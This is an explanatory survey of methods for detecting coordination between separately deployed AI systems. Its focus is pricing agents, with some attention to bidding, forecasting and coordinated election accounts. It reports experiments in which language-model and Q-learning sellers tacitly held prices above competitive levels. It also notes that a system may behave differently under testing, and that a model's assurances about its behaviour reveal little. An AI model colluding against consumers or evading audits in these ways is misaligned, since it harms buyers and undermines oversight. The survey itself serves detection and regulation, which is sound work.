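# Detecting coordination between separately run AI systems in markets and elections

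## What has to be detected, and what independence means

Companies, traders and political campaigns now let AI systems make many of their decisions, such as what to charge, what to bid, and what to post and to whom. Each party's system should decide on its own and for that party alone. Detecting coordination means finding out whether the systems do so, usually from outside and with incomplete records. Pricing is the best-studied case. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, cite an estimate that algorithms helped price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon's marketplace in 2015. They also cite a count of more than 130 companies selling pricing algorithms in 2021.

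*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) describes two firms, say booksellers with the same stock. Each manager buys software that experiments with pricing rules and keeps whichever earns most. Neither manager knows about the other's purchase or understands how the program works. Profits dip slightly at first, then rise as prices rise, and both managers keep the software. What would show that the two programs are coordinating, given that they never exchange a message?

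### Independence, coordination and collusion

The booksellers' programs are separately run systems, meaning AI systems that different parties deploy or that someone presents as deployed by different parties. The second case matters most in elections, where the typical concern is coordinated accounts (social-media accounts that appear unconnected but act under common direction).

Independent systems can respond to one another. A bookseller whose rival cuts prices loses customers, and often does best to cut its own prices too, without any intent to cooperate. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, call a firm competitive if each price it sets earns it as much as possible in the current period, given how the others behave. Such firms still raise prices at the same time when everyone's costs go up.

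Coordination is dependence between systems' actions that a common response to public information doesn't explain. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of others. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) formally defines it as participants holding their payoffs above the competitive level while a third party's welfare falls below it. Much coordination is not collusion. If two sellers' systems rely on the same faulty demand forecast and underprice on the same days, their actions are dependent because they share a source of error, but both sellers lose money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists distinguishing useful cooperation from harmful collusion among the field's open problems.

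Collusion is explicit when the parties agree on it through messages, and tacit when they sustain it only by observing and responding to each other's actions. If Harrington's booksellers are colluding, they are doing it tacitly.

### The dispute over what counts as collusion

Harrington distinguishes collusion from the high prices that result from it. In his account, firms collude when their strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme, in which a firm that keeps to the high price can expect its rivals to do the same and a firm that departs from it can expect retaliation. He illustrates this with two firms that each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 3 if both choose high and 2 if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. In a single round, the low price is more profitable whatever the other firm does. If the game repeats and each firm answers an undercut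 with low prices for a fixed number of rounds, undercutting gains 1 at first and costs 1 in every round of punishment. Two rounds of punishment are then enough to make undercutting unprofitable, provided that the firms value future profit almost as much as present profit.

The reason to insist on such a scheme is that prices can be high without one. Regulation can hold them up. Chassang and Ortner point out that in markets where customers must spend time or money searching for a better offer, every firm may charge the monopoly price even in a single round, when no firm can later reward or punish another. They also note that a firm can fail to maximise its current profit because it misjudges its rivals or makes a mistake.

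Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, judge by prices instead. High prices harm consumers whatever process produced them, and nobody, including the firms that deploy large language models (the systems behind chatbots), can yet read that process reliably in these models. They therefore test whether the agents settle on stable prices and measure how far those prices are above the competitive level. Two of their language-model agents, instructed to value long-run profit, settled about 22% above it. Bichler and colleagues also define collusion by its outcome, as persistently high prices that learning algorithms produce without anyone having designed them to. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) considerably strengthens the case for this approach. It shows that learning firms can get stuck at high prices even when their strategies include no punishment, so a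 test for retaliation would find nothing even though customers were still paying those prices.

A third position, closest to legal practice, uses communication as the test. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), US courts have read the main antitrust statute as requiring an express agreement, in the form of overt communication. Harrington attributes this to the consequences of errors. Nobody could observe managers' reasons for setting their prices, so a message between rivals was the best evidence available. But he observes that communication is neither necessary nor sufficient for a common understanding. For example, two firms may promise each other to raise prices, and only one may do it.

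An investigator can start work without settling this, but has to say which kind of collusion a finding bears on. If a test finds no retaliation, that counts as evidence against collusion in Harrington's sense but doesn't bear on Keppo and colleagues' criteria. The booksellers' high prices may meet those criteria and still be too little evidence for a US court without messages between the sellers.

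### Four routes and an innocent explanation

Systems that should be independent can come to act together by four routes:

- One party may secretly run them all, which is the usual suspicion with political accounts.
- The systems may exchange messages, in the open or hidden inside ordinary-looking text.
- Each may have learned how the others respond, as happened when Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other and watched them reach high prices without communicating.
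- The systems may have a shared origin, meaning that they depend on the same base model, supplier, data or operator, and for that reason react alike.

On shared origin, Harrington quotes a 2017 US Department of Justice statement that rivals who unknowingly buy the same pricing software may end up with aligned prices without any agreement.

All four have the same innocent alternative explanation, a shared response to public news. When the price of crude oil rises, so does the wholesale price of gasoline, and every filling station in a town raises its price by about the same amount at about the same time. Two hundred accounts that post within a minute of a candidate's blunder may simply be reacting to the same debate. Most of the methods therefore work with the residual, the part of a price, bid or posting pattern that remains after an analyst has accounted for public information. Two filling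 stations can have unrelated residuals even when their prices move almost together.

But if the analyst misses a cost that both stations share, it stays in both residuals and looks like coordination. Harrington doubts that the available data usually let an economist distinguish coordination from a shared cost with the confidence a court needs. He is probably right about courts, but an investigator who only has to decide where to look next needs less confidence.

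### How high is high

To say that prices are high, one needs something to measure them against. The competitive benchmark is the price or bid to expect if each party did the best it could for itself in a single round. Economists call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium: no seller could earn more by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. The monopoly level is the price that a single owner of all the sellers would choose, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines it for two firms. The collusion index places the observed price between the two:

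collusion index = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) simulates a market with two sellers, where a unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. The trained sellers settled at an average price of 1.775. That is 0.302 above the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 0.452 above it, so the index is 0.302/0.452, or 0.67. Even the competitive price is 47% above cost, because the sellers' products differ a little and a seller that raises its price keeps some of its customers. A healthy margin alone is therefore not evidence of coordination.

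The same index can be calculated with profits in place of prices. In this market each seller earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price, 0.322 at the observed price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, which gives a profit index of roughly 0.87. This is higher than the price index because profit rises steeply as prices first move above the competitive level, then flattens out near the monopoly price. Sellers whose prices are two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level therefore already earn most of the extra profit.

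Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. If both sellers in the same market charged 2.30, the price index would be 1.83, but the profit index would drop to about 0.19 because so many customers would stay away. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found this in an experiment with four language models as sellers. Markets made up only of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano captured none of the monopoly gain because their prices had drifted above the monopoly level, yet on the profit index alone they looked like healthy competition. Lee therefore reports both indices, and anyone who has the data for them should do the same.

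Both versions of the index depend on the market as well as the price. Lee's market has the same costs and the same kind of demand but four sellers, which moves the benchmarks to 1.331 and 2.054, so a price of 1.775 would score 0.61 there. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that if buyers had to buy from one of the sellers, the monopoly price would have no upper limit, which would make the index meaningless. Researchers know costs and demand exactly in a simulation, but in a real market somebody has to estimate them, and any error carries over into the index. Even a correct score of 0.67 measures only how high prices are, not how they got there.

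### Two ways to be wrong

A screen is a statistical check on observed behaviour that picks out cases for investigation but proves nothing by itself. Two numbers describe how well a screen or any other test works: the false-positive rate, which is how often it flags independent systems, and power, which is how often it flags coordinated ones. A stricter threshold lowers both, so either number means little without the other.

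When coordination is rare, even a fairly accurate screen can produce mostly false flags. Suppose that 20 markets in 1,000 are coordinated, and that a screen has a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%. It will flag 16 of the coordinated markets and 49 of the independent ones, so about three flags in four will be wrong. That is tolerable if a flag leads only to a closer look, but fining firms because of a flag would do serious harm, and not just to those wrongly accused. Harrington expects that if parallel price changes counted as proof, competing firms would delay their price cuts to look innocent.

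The limit on false positives also has to hold under every innocent explanation being considered. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard statistical rule of taking the highest false-positive rate across all these explanations. A screen tuned on quiet months can far exceed the limit in the month of an oil shock. Chassang and Ortner favour "safe tests", which competitive firms pass with near certainty given enough data, whatever their costs and demand. These tests have less power, because a cartel also passes if some competitive explanation fits its conduct. Rose and colleagues know of no single test that is best for every size of colluding group and every strength of signal.

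### What the investigator can get hold of

Detecting coordination depends heavily on access to the systems involved, which is harder to get when they are run separately. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several may share a platform under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the last two cases, no participant can inspect the whole system, and an investigator will often have one firm's records and only public traces of the other agents' activity.

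Harrington points out that a program's strategy, unlike a human manager's, exists in its code, so an investigator with legal powers could read it, or feed the program market data and record the prices it sets. The second approach is helped by a frozen policy, which is a trained system's decision rule with learning switched off, because the investigator can then repeat a test without changing the system. But a program may behave differently when it is tested. Chassang and Ortner give the example of Volkswagen's engine software, which kept emissions low under test conditions but not on the road.

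A system's own logs can be used to calculate its swap regret, the extra profit it would have made by consistently replacing one of its past choices with another (for instance, charging 1.70 every time it charged 1.80). *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes that regulators test for collusion from data, without having to show that anyone communicated.

| What the investigator has | Check it allows | Routes it can reveal |
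|---|---|---|
| Public behaviour: prices, bids, trades, posts | Compare prices or bids with the competitive benchmark; test whether residuals move together | All four can leave traces here, though seldom ones that identify the route |
| A system's own logs: its choices, its profits and what it knew at the time | Calculate swap regret | Mainly learned responses; also messages or a hidden common operator, where these made the system pass up profit |
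| The ability to query or alter a system | Force a price change or replace a partner and record the response; give several systems the same inputs and compare the outputs | Learned responses; shared origin |
| The systems' messages | Search for agreements and hidden signals | Messages; a hidden common operator, if its instructions travel through them |

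## How pricing systems come to keep prices high without talking

A reward-punishment scheme of the kind Harrington describes works only if the sellers give enough weight to future profit. Economists measure this weight with a discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit earned in the next round. At 0.95, profit in the next round counts almost as much as profit in the current one, and at 0 only current profit counts.

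### When it pays to hold a high price

Suppose that two sellers each earn 10 per round while both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts earns 15 in that round, but from then on both charge the competitive price and earn 6. With a discount factor of d, holding the high price forever is worth 10/(1 − d), and undercutting is worth 15 + 6d/(1 − d). Setting the two equal gives the lowest discount factor at which holding pays:

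minimum discount factor = (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − competitive profit)

Here that is (15 − 10)/(15 − 6), or about 0.56. Keppo and colleagues prove that in a simple market with two sellers that never return to the high price after either one cuts it, the high price lasts only if both sellers meet this condition. The condition gets harder to meet as the high price rises, because undercutting then earns more.

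Information about rivals' prices matters as well as patience, because a seller can only punish a cut that it notices. If the rival detects an undercut with probability r, the minimum patience in this example becomes 5/(5 + 4r). That is 0.71 if the rival notices half of all undercuts. If it notices none, the minimum is 1, which no seller reaches.

Most experiments in this field use the simulated market from the previous section, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. The condition is easy to meet there. A discount factor of about 0.39 is enough for two sellers to hold the monopoly price, as is about 0.56 for the four sellers in Lee's version, and experimenters commonly set it at 0.95. But meeting the condition only means that high prices can last. Many other outcomes can last too, and Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues stress in *How language model agents reshape price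 competition* (2026) that the theory doesn't predict which of them a particular way of learning will reach.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Much of the research on that question goes back to the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which two programs set prices in this market without knowing the demand formula. The programs used Q-learning, a method that builds up a table of what each price is worth in each situation. One round goes like this:

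1. The program looks up its current situation, which is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round.
2. For that situation the table holds an estimate, for every possible price, of the total discounted profit that will follow from charging it. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, and it does this less and less often as training goes on.
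3. The program receives its profit for the round, and the two new prices become its next situation.
4. It moves the estimate for the price it charged part of the way towards what it has just experienced. In the version that Keppo and colleagues describe, the new estimate is 0.85 × the old estimate + 0.15 × (this round's profit + 0.95 × the highest estimate in the new situation).

Suppose the profits are again 15, 10 and 6, and both sellers charged the high price last round. The program's estimates are 200 for staying high and 210 for undercutting, so it undercuts and earns 15. If the highest estimate in its new situation is only 130, perhaps because the rival tends to answer with a low price, the estimate for undercutting becomes 0.85 × 210 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.95 × 130), or about 199. That is below 200, so the next time both prices are high, the program will not undercut. Because each situation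 includes the rival's last price, the table can come to hold a rule about retaliation that nobody wrote into it.

Training ended once the best price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds. By then the programs were charging well above the competitive price. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, reran the experiment with the original code translated into another programming language and confirmed the result, finding a profit index between 0.7 and 0.9. Two sellers in this market reach that range when both charge about 1.70 to 1.80. Schildknecht also confirmed that the programs learn to fight a price war and then return to the high price, which looks like the reward-punishment scheme in Harrington's definition of collusion.

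### High prices as a by-product of learning

Other economists explain such prices without any threat. Imagine a simpler program that keeps only an average profit for each of two prices. By chance, it mostly tried each price while its rival was charging the same one. Its averages are about 10 for the high price and 6 for the low one, so it keeps charging the high price. It has never learned that a low price against a high-priced rival would earn 15. If the rival's program has had the same experience, both prices stay high, even though either program could profit from a cut and neither would punish one.

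Lee reviews several studies that support this. Abada and Lambin (2023) show that seemingly collusive prices can come from too little exploration. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) obtained high prices from bandit algorithms, which in their basic form estimate the profit from each price without recording the rival's last move, and so cannot learn to punish the rival. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) trace the effect to the learning rule itself. They describe a process they call spontaneous coupling, in which the two programs' estimates start to rise and fall together although the programs exchange no information.

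Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from counterfactual payoffs, which are what its other prices would have earned against the price its rival charged. In the example above, such a program would calculate a payoff of 15 for the low price the first time its rival charged the high price, and would then undercut the rival.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues ran seven learning algorithms against each other in all 28 pairings, for 10 million rounds each, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings without a bandit algorithm called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. UCB favours prices whose profit might still turn out to be high, and learns only from its own profit. When two UCB programs competed, their prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. Two programs that worked out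 what every price would have earned reached competitive prices within the first 10,000 rounds, while pairs without that ability typically took about 600,000. At one price change a minute, 600,000 rounds take more than a year, so customers could pay high prices for a long time even where prices eventually become competitive.

This result shows that high prices between learning programs can depend on the choice of algorithm. It doesn't refute Calvano and colleagues, because Q-learning was not among the seven algorithms and the cheaper seller won every sale, which makes undercutting unusually attractive. Only a forced price cut would reveal whether the threat of retaliation also keeps prices high.

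### Language models as sellers

A Q-learning program needs so much practice that few firms could let one learn on live customers. A language model is already trained on a vast amount of text and can set prices from the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models also come to charge high prices. They put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market. In each round, a copy received its cost, a hint about the highest sensible price, the plans and insights it had written down in the previous round, and up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price.

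Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore different pricing strategies. P1 added a warning against anything that would "undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion. They ran each prompt 21 times, with 300 rounds per run.

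Over the last 50 rounds, both prompts, P1 and P2, led to prices and profits above the competitive level. P1 led to much higher prices than P2, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The extra information in P2 doesn't explain the gap, because agents with P1 consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether lowering a price usually increases sales.

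The agents' notes suggest that they may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and more of them came from agents given prompt P1 than from those given P2. Fish and colleagues then rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly margin on average. The notes therefore influence the price, though the effect of this sentence alone was small.

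*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeats the experiment with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The wording again affected prices, with P1 producing higher prices than P2, but the high prices were only partly reproduced. Only about 5% of runs with P1 exceeded the monopoly price, and the average price with P2 was below the competitive level.

An investigator can therefore conclude little from a harmless-looking prompt, and asking the system does not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into a cartel if it helped them set prices, it said it would not. A merchant could act in good faith throughout and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

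### How many sellers, and how different

Fish and colleagues' main experiment used two copies of one model with the same prompt. Real competitors are likely to differ, so Keppo and colleagues tested which differences matter. Their agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, with about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Patient agents had instructions to maximise profit with a discount factor of 0.95, and myopic agents had a discount factor of 0. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. They ran each set-up ten times.

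| Sellers | Average rounds until prices settled | Price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | 159 | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without the rival's past prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program with a frozen policy | never | 1.51 | 2% |
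| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | never | 1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | never | 1.51 | 3% |

Where prices never settled, the figure is the lowest price that any seller charged in the final round, so the average was probably higher.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between such agents is fragile. Unequal patience and unequal data each cut the price considerably, as the repeated-game condition predicts. The agent without its rival's past prices picked a price near 1.60 and kept to it. In the run the paper describes in detail, its rival first tried a higher price, got no response, and settled just below it at 1.55. Model size made almost no difference to the price. The larger model held a steady price from early on, and the smaller one gradually began to follow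 it.

The 10% figure for unequal patience needn't involve any collusion by the myopic agent. In the run described in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. Under the demand formula, a seller charging 1.60 against a rival at 1.65 earns within 1% of the most it could make in a single round, so the myopic agent had little to gain from changing its price. One patient seller was enough to raise both prices.

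The results for larger markets need correcting, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, to 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Against these benchmarks, three agents priced 46% above the competitive level, four agents 23% above and five agents 15% above. Three agents had reached the monopoly price for their market, 2.00. Prices fell as the number of agents grew from three to five, in line with the usual view that larger groups find collusion harder, but even five agents did not compete fully.

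Results from a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, complicate the conclusion further. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the set-ups with it, five times each. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price of about 1.92. Unequal patience lowered the average to 2.00 and unequal data lowered it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count these drops as weaker collusion, as they were with DeepSeek. But with GPT-5-mini, making the agents different moved them closer to the best result a cartel could get. If both sellers charge the average price, the profit index is about 0.14 at 2.31 and about 0.96 at 2.00.

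### Mixing models from different vendors

Lee tested sellers whose pricing tools run on models from different companies, perhaps the most likely difference between sellers in practice. The four models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model, each with reasoning at its lowest setting. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, each with a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' P1 prompt and a record of the last 20 rounds. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The table gives the average profit index over the last 50 rounds. Each model ran two of the four sellers, except where the table pairs a model with itself, in which case it ran all four.

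| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| GPT | | | | −0.15 |

The index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The index depended on which models were present. Gemini and Claude together came closer to the monopoly profit than either did alone, and adding Gemini to DeepSeek tripled the index. The index was clearly lower only when all four models were in one market, where it was 0.02 and half the runs ended near the competitive level. The estimates for individual pairs are less certain, since none remains statistically significant once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

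The price paths explain much of this, and look more like inertia than threats. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed where they stopped. After that, a Gemini seller newly undercut by a rival cut its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices settled at 3.00, which hurt the sellers as well as their customers. Gemini raised prices in mixed markets because its prices started and stopped higher.

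Gemini also gained less from leading prices up than its partners did. In the markets with DeepSeek, Gemini's price averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79, and that small gap moved a good part of the extra profit to DeepSeek. An investigator who looks for the seller that led prices up may therefore find one of the sellers that profited least. GPT-5 nano instead affected stability. Its prices kept moving, and only 11 of the 100 runs that included it settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

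### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies varied different things. Keppo and colleagues found large effects when they gave agents different goals or information. Lee's models all had the same goal and information, and differed only in who had built them. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the model, pairing a large one with a small one, the price hardly moved either. Lee also cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models chose quantities instead of prices, and pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

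The two studies also had different starting points. Keppo and colleagues began with a pair of agents that reached high prices in every run, so a new partner had far more room to lower prices than to raise them. Two of Lee's four models rarely sustained profitable high prices on their own, so a better partner could help. In both studies, one participant that does not settle on a price seems to undermine high prices in a similar way. In Keppo and colleagues' markets it was the Q-learning program, and in Lee's it was GPT-5 nano. This might also explain why margins at German filling stations rose only after both local rivals had adopted pricing software.

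Other differences in design could contribute. Lee used four sellers in every market and judged them mainly by profit, while Keppo and colleagues mostly compared pairs and judged them by price. The GPT-5-mini results show that these two measures can move in opposite directions. Keppo and colleagues also stopped a run once prices had been close together for 100 rounds. Lee used no stopping rule because a trial had shown that one would cut off late price changes more in some models than in others. Neither study shows how much each of these differences mattered.

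The two studies give little support to the idea that a market is safe because its sellers bought their pricing systems from different vendors. Differences in goals and data look more promising as safeguards, but the GPT-5-mini results are a reason for caution about these too.

### What the system gets to see

The length of the record, 100 rounds in one study and 20 in the other, is a less likely explanation. Bichler and colleagues tested it along with other deployment settings, the choices a firm makes when it connects a model to its market. They started with two agents that were set up much like Fish and colleagues' and charged roughly the monopoly price. They then changed the settings, running each variant five times. Shortening the record did not lower prices, and it made no difference whether the agent named a single price or gave probabilities for a range of prices.

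The price index depended on how much information the agents had. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the round-by-round record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. When the agents also gave probabilities and made a new decision only every 50 rounds, the index fell to 0.13. Results varied widely between runs, so the effect sizes are rough, but the direction agrees with Keppo and colleagues' result for unequal data.

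Hiding prices does not guarantee competition, however. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that had the full record with one that had only a summary, in the market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. When both could see the other's price, their prices settled near the ceiling of 0.36 and together they earned 98% of the monopoly profit. When the agent with the summary could no longer see its rival's price, it still learned from its own sales that high prices were selling, and raised its price. The other agent repeatedly raised its price to the top, then undercut its rival to win back customers. The market price averaged 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level. The agent with less information took most of the combined profit in both cases. Its share was 66% when prices were visible, and it matched its rival's ceiling price in two thirds of the last 100 rounds and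 charged slightly less in the rest. Its share rose to 71% when its rival's price was hidden, and it was the cheaper seller in about three quarters of the last 100 rounds.

These are single runs, so they can't establish how often such patterns occur. The same limit applies to a comparison of market sizes, in which four agents with the full record held the ceiling price, while three repeatedly undercut each other and then raised their prices again. Keppo and colleagues found the reverse, but the comparison at least shows that adding a seller doesn't reliably lower prices.

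The repeated runs with identical agents give firmer evidence of how much the settings matter. In the same market, buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade when both agents had the full record and set a new price every round. They kept 95% when both agents worked from summaries, could not see each other's prices and made a new decision every 25 or 50 rounds. An investigator who knows only which model a seller uses and what its prompt says therefore can't tell which outcome to expect. The investigator would also need records of what market data the system received, in what form, and how often it could change its price.

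## How systems behave alike because they share a model, a supplier or an operator

Two sellers' systems can set the same price even if neither has seen the other's prices. In Lee's experiment, the Gemini sellers all opened at one price and the Claude sellers all at another, before any of them had a rival's price to respond to. The sellers in each group were copies of one model that had read the same instructions.

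### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose three lenders each use a system that wrongly turns down 10% of sound applicants. If the errors are independent, all three turn down 0.1% of sound applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the systems are identical, all three turn down the same 10%, so a hundred times as many sound applicants can't get a loan from any of the three.

Most real cases lie in between. If the systems follow a common source on half of the applicants and judge the other half independently, they all err together on about 5% of applicants (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%). Each system still has an error rate of 10%, so an auditor can't tell these situations apart by testing the systems one at a time, and has to compare their decisions on the same applicants.

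The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that move exactly together. It is 0.5 in the half-shared example. When someone averages the forecasts of k equally good systems whose errors correlate at r, the average is only as reliable as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent systems. For three systems whose errors correlate at 0.5, the formula gives the equivalent of 1.5 independent systems.

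### One model under different prompts

Firms that license the same base model usually write their own prompts, but a prompt does not change the model's parameters. A pattern in public data that leads the model to bid high under one prompt will therefore tend to do so under another. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a residual correlation of 0.053 between bidding agents running the same model with different prompts, compared with 0.0001 between agents running different models.

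Fish and colleagues' experiment showed that changing the prompt can greatly change the average price. Two sellers with different prompts are not necessarily independent, though, because one can charge more on average while both still raise and lower their prices on the same days.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and they share some of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, the models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others,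 so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance.

On the second leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This suggests that vendors' models may become more alike as they improve. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An investigator who finds agreement that high has good reason to ask whether the models share an origin.

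Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, instead compared three models' probability forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula above, though Spiro gives 1.3.

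These coefficients are weaker evidence of shared origin than they look, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. If two people answer every question with independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the questions turn out yes, their errors correlate at 0.75. Comparing forecasts only among questions with the same outcome would remove this effect. Kim and colleagues' comparison of how 20 models rated job applicants has the same weakness, because it subtracts the same human rating from each model's score.

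Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to overestimate the same kinds of event as the models. The correlation was 0.87, but it is based on only five topics. If the pattern is real, the models probably picked up these errors from human writing, and two traders could make the same mistake without both using AI.

### Why forecasts agree more than bids

Models from different companies seem to agree more when they forecast than when they bid. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the tasks. A forecasting question has a correct answer, and all competent models move towards it. They also rely on overlapping evidence, so when that evidence is misleading, they tend to err in the same direction. An auction has no single correct bid, so one model may bid cautiously and another aggressively.

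The explanation is plausible, but the gap between 0.77 and 0.0001 exaggerates the difference because Xu and colleagues, unlike Spiro, removed everything that an order's public features could explain before correlating the bids. When they accounted for only two of the six features, the correlation between different models was still 0.023, so the adjustment alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Hiring has elements of both tasks, since some applicants are plainly unsuitable but employers can reasonably disagree about the rest. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms with the same vacancy, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of them (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. If all the firms used one model and one ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from a pool, about 20% got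 none. Using different models therefore reduced the overlap considerably without removing it, though some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any competent employer would have rejected.

### A better algorithm that makes joint decisions worse

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. The obvious danger is that the decision-makers all fail at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

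In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list still available.

Suppose that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates in the wrong order, a firm's hire is worth on average:

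| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, their hires are worth 6.18 on average, less than the 6.21 they would have had with their own evaluators. The firm that hires first benefits from the more accurate list, and its hire averages 7.36 instead of 7.14. The firm that hires second has to take the runner-up on the same list, who averages 5.00. With its own evaluators, it could have found a good candidate whom the first firm had ranked too low, and its hire would have averaged 5.27.

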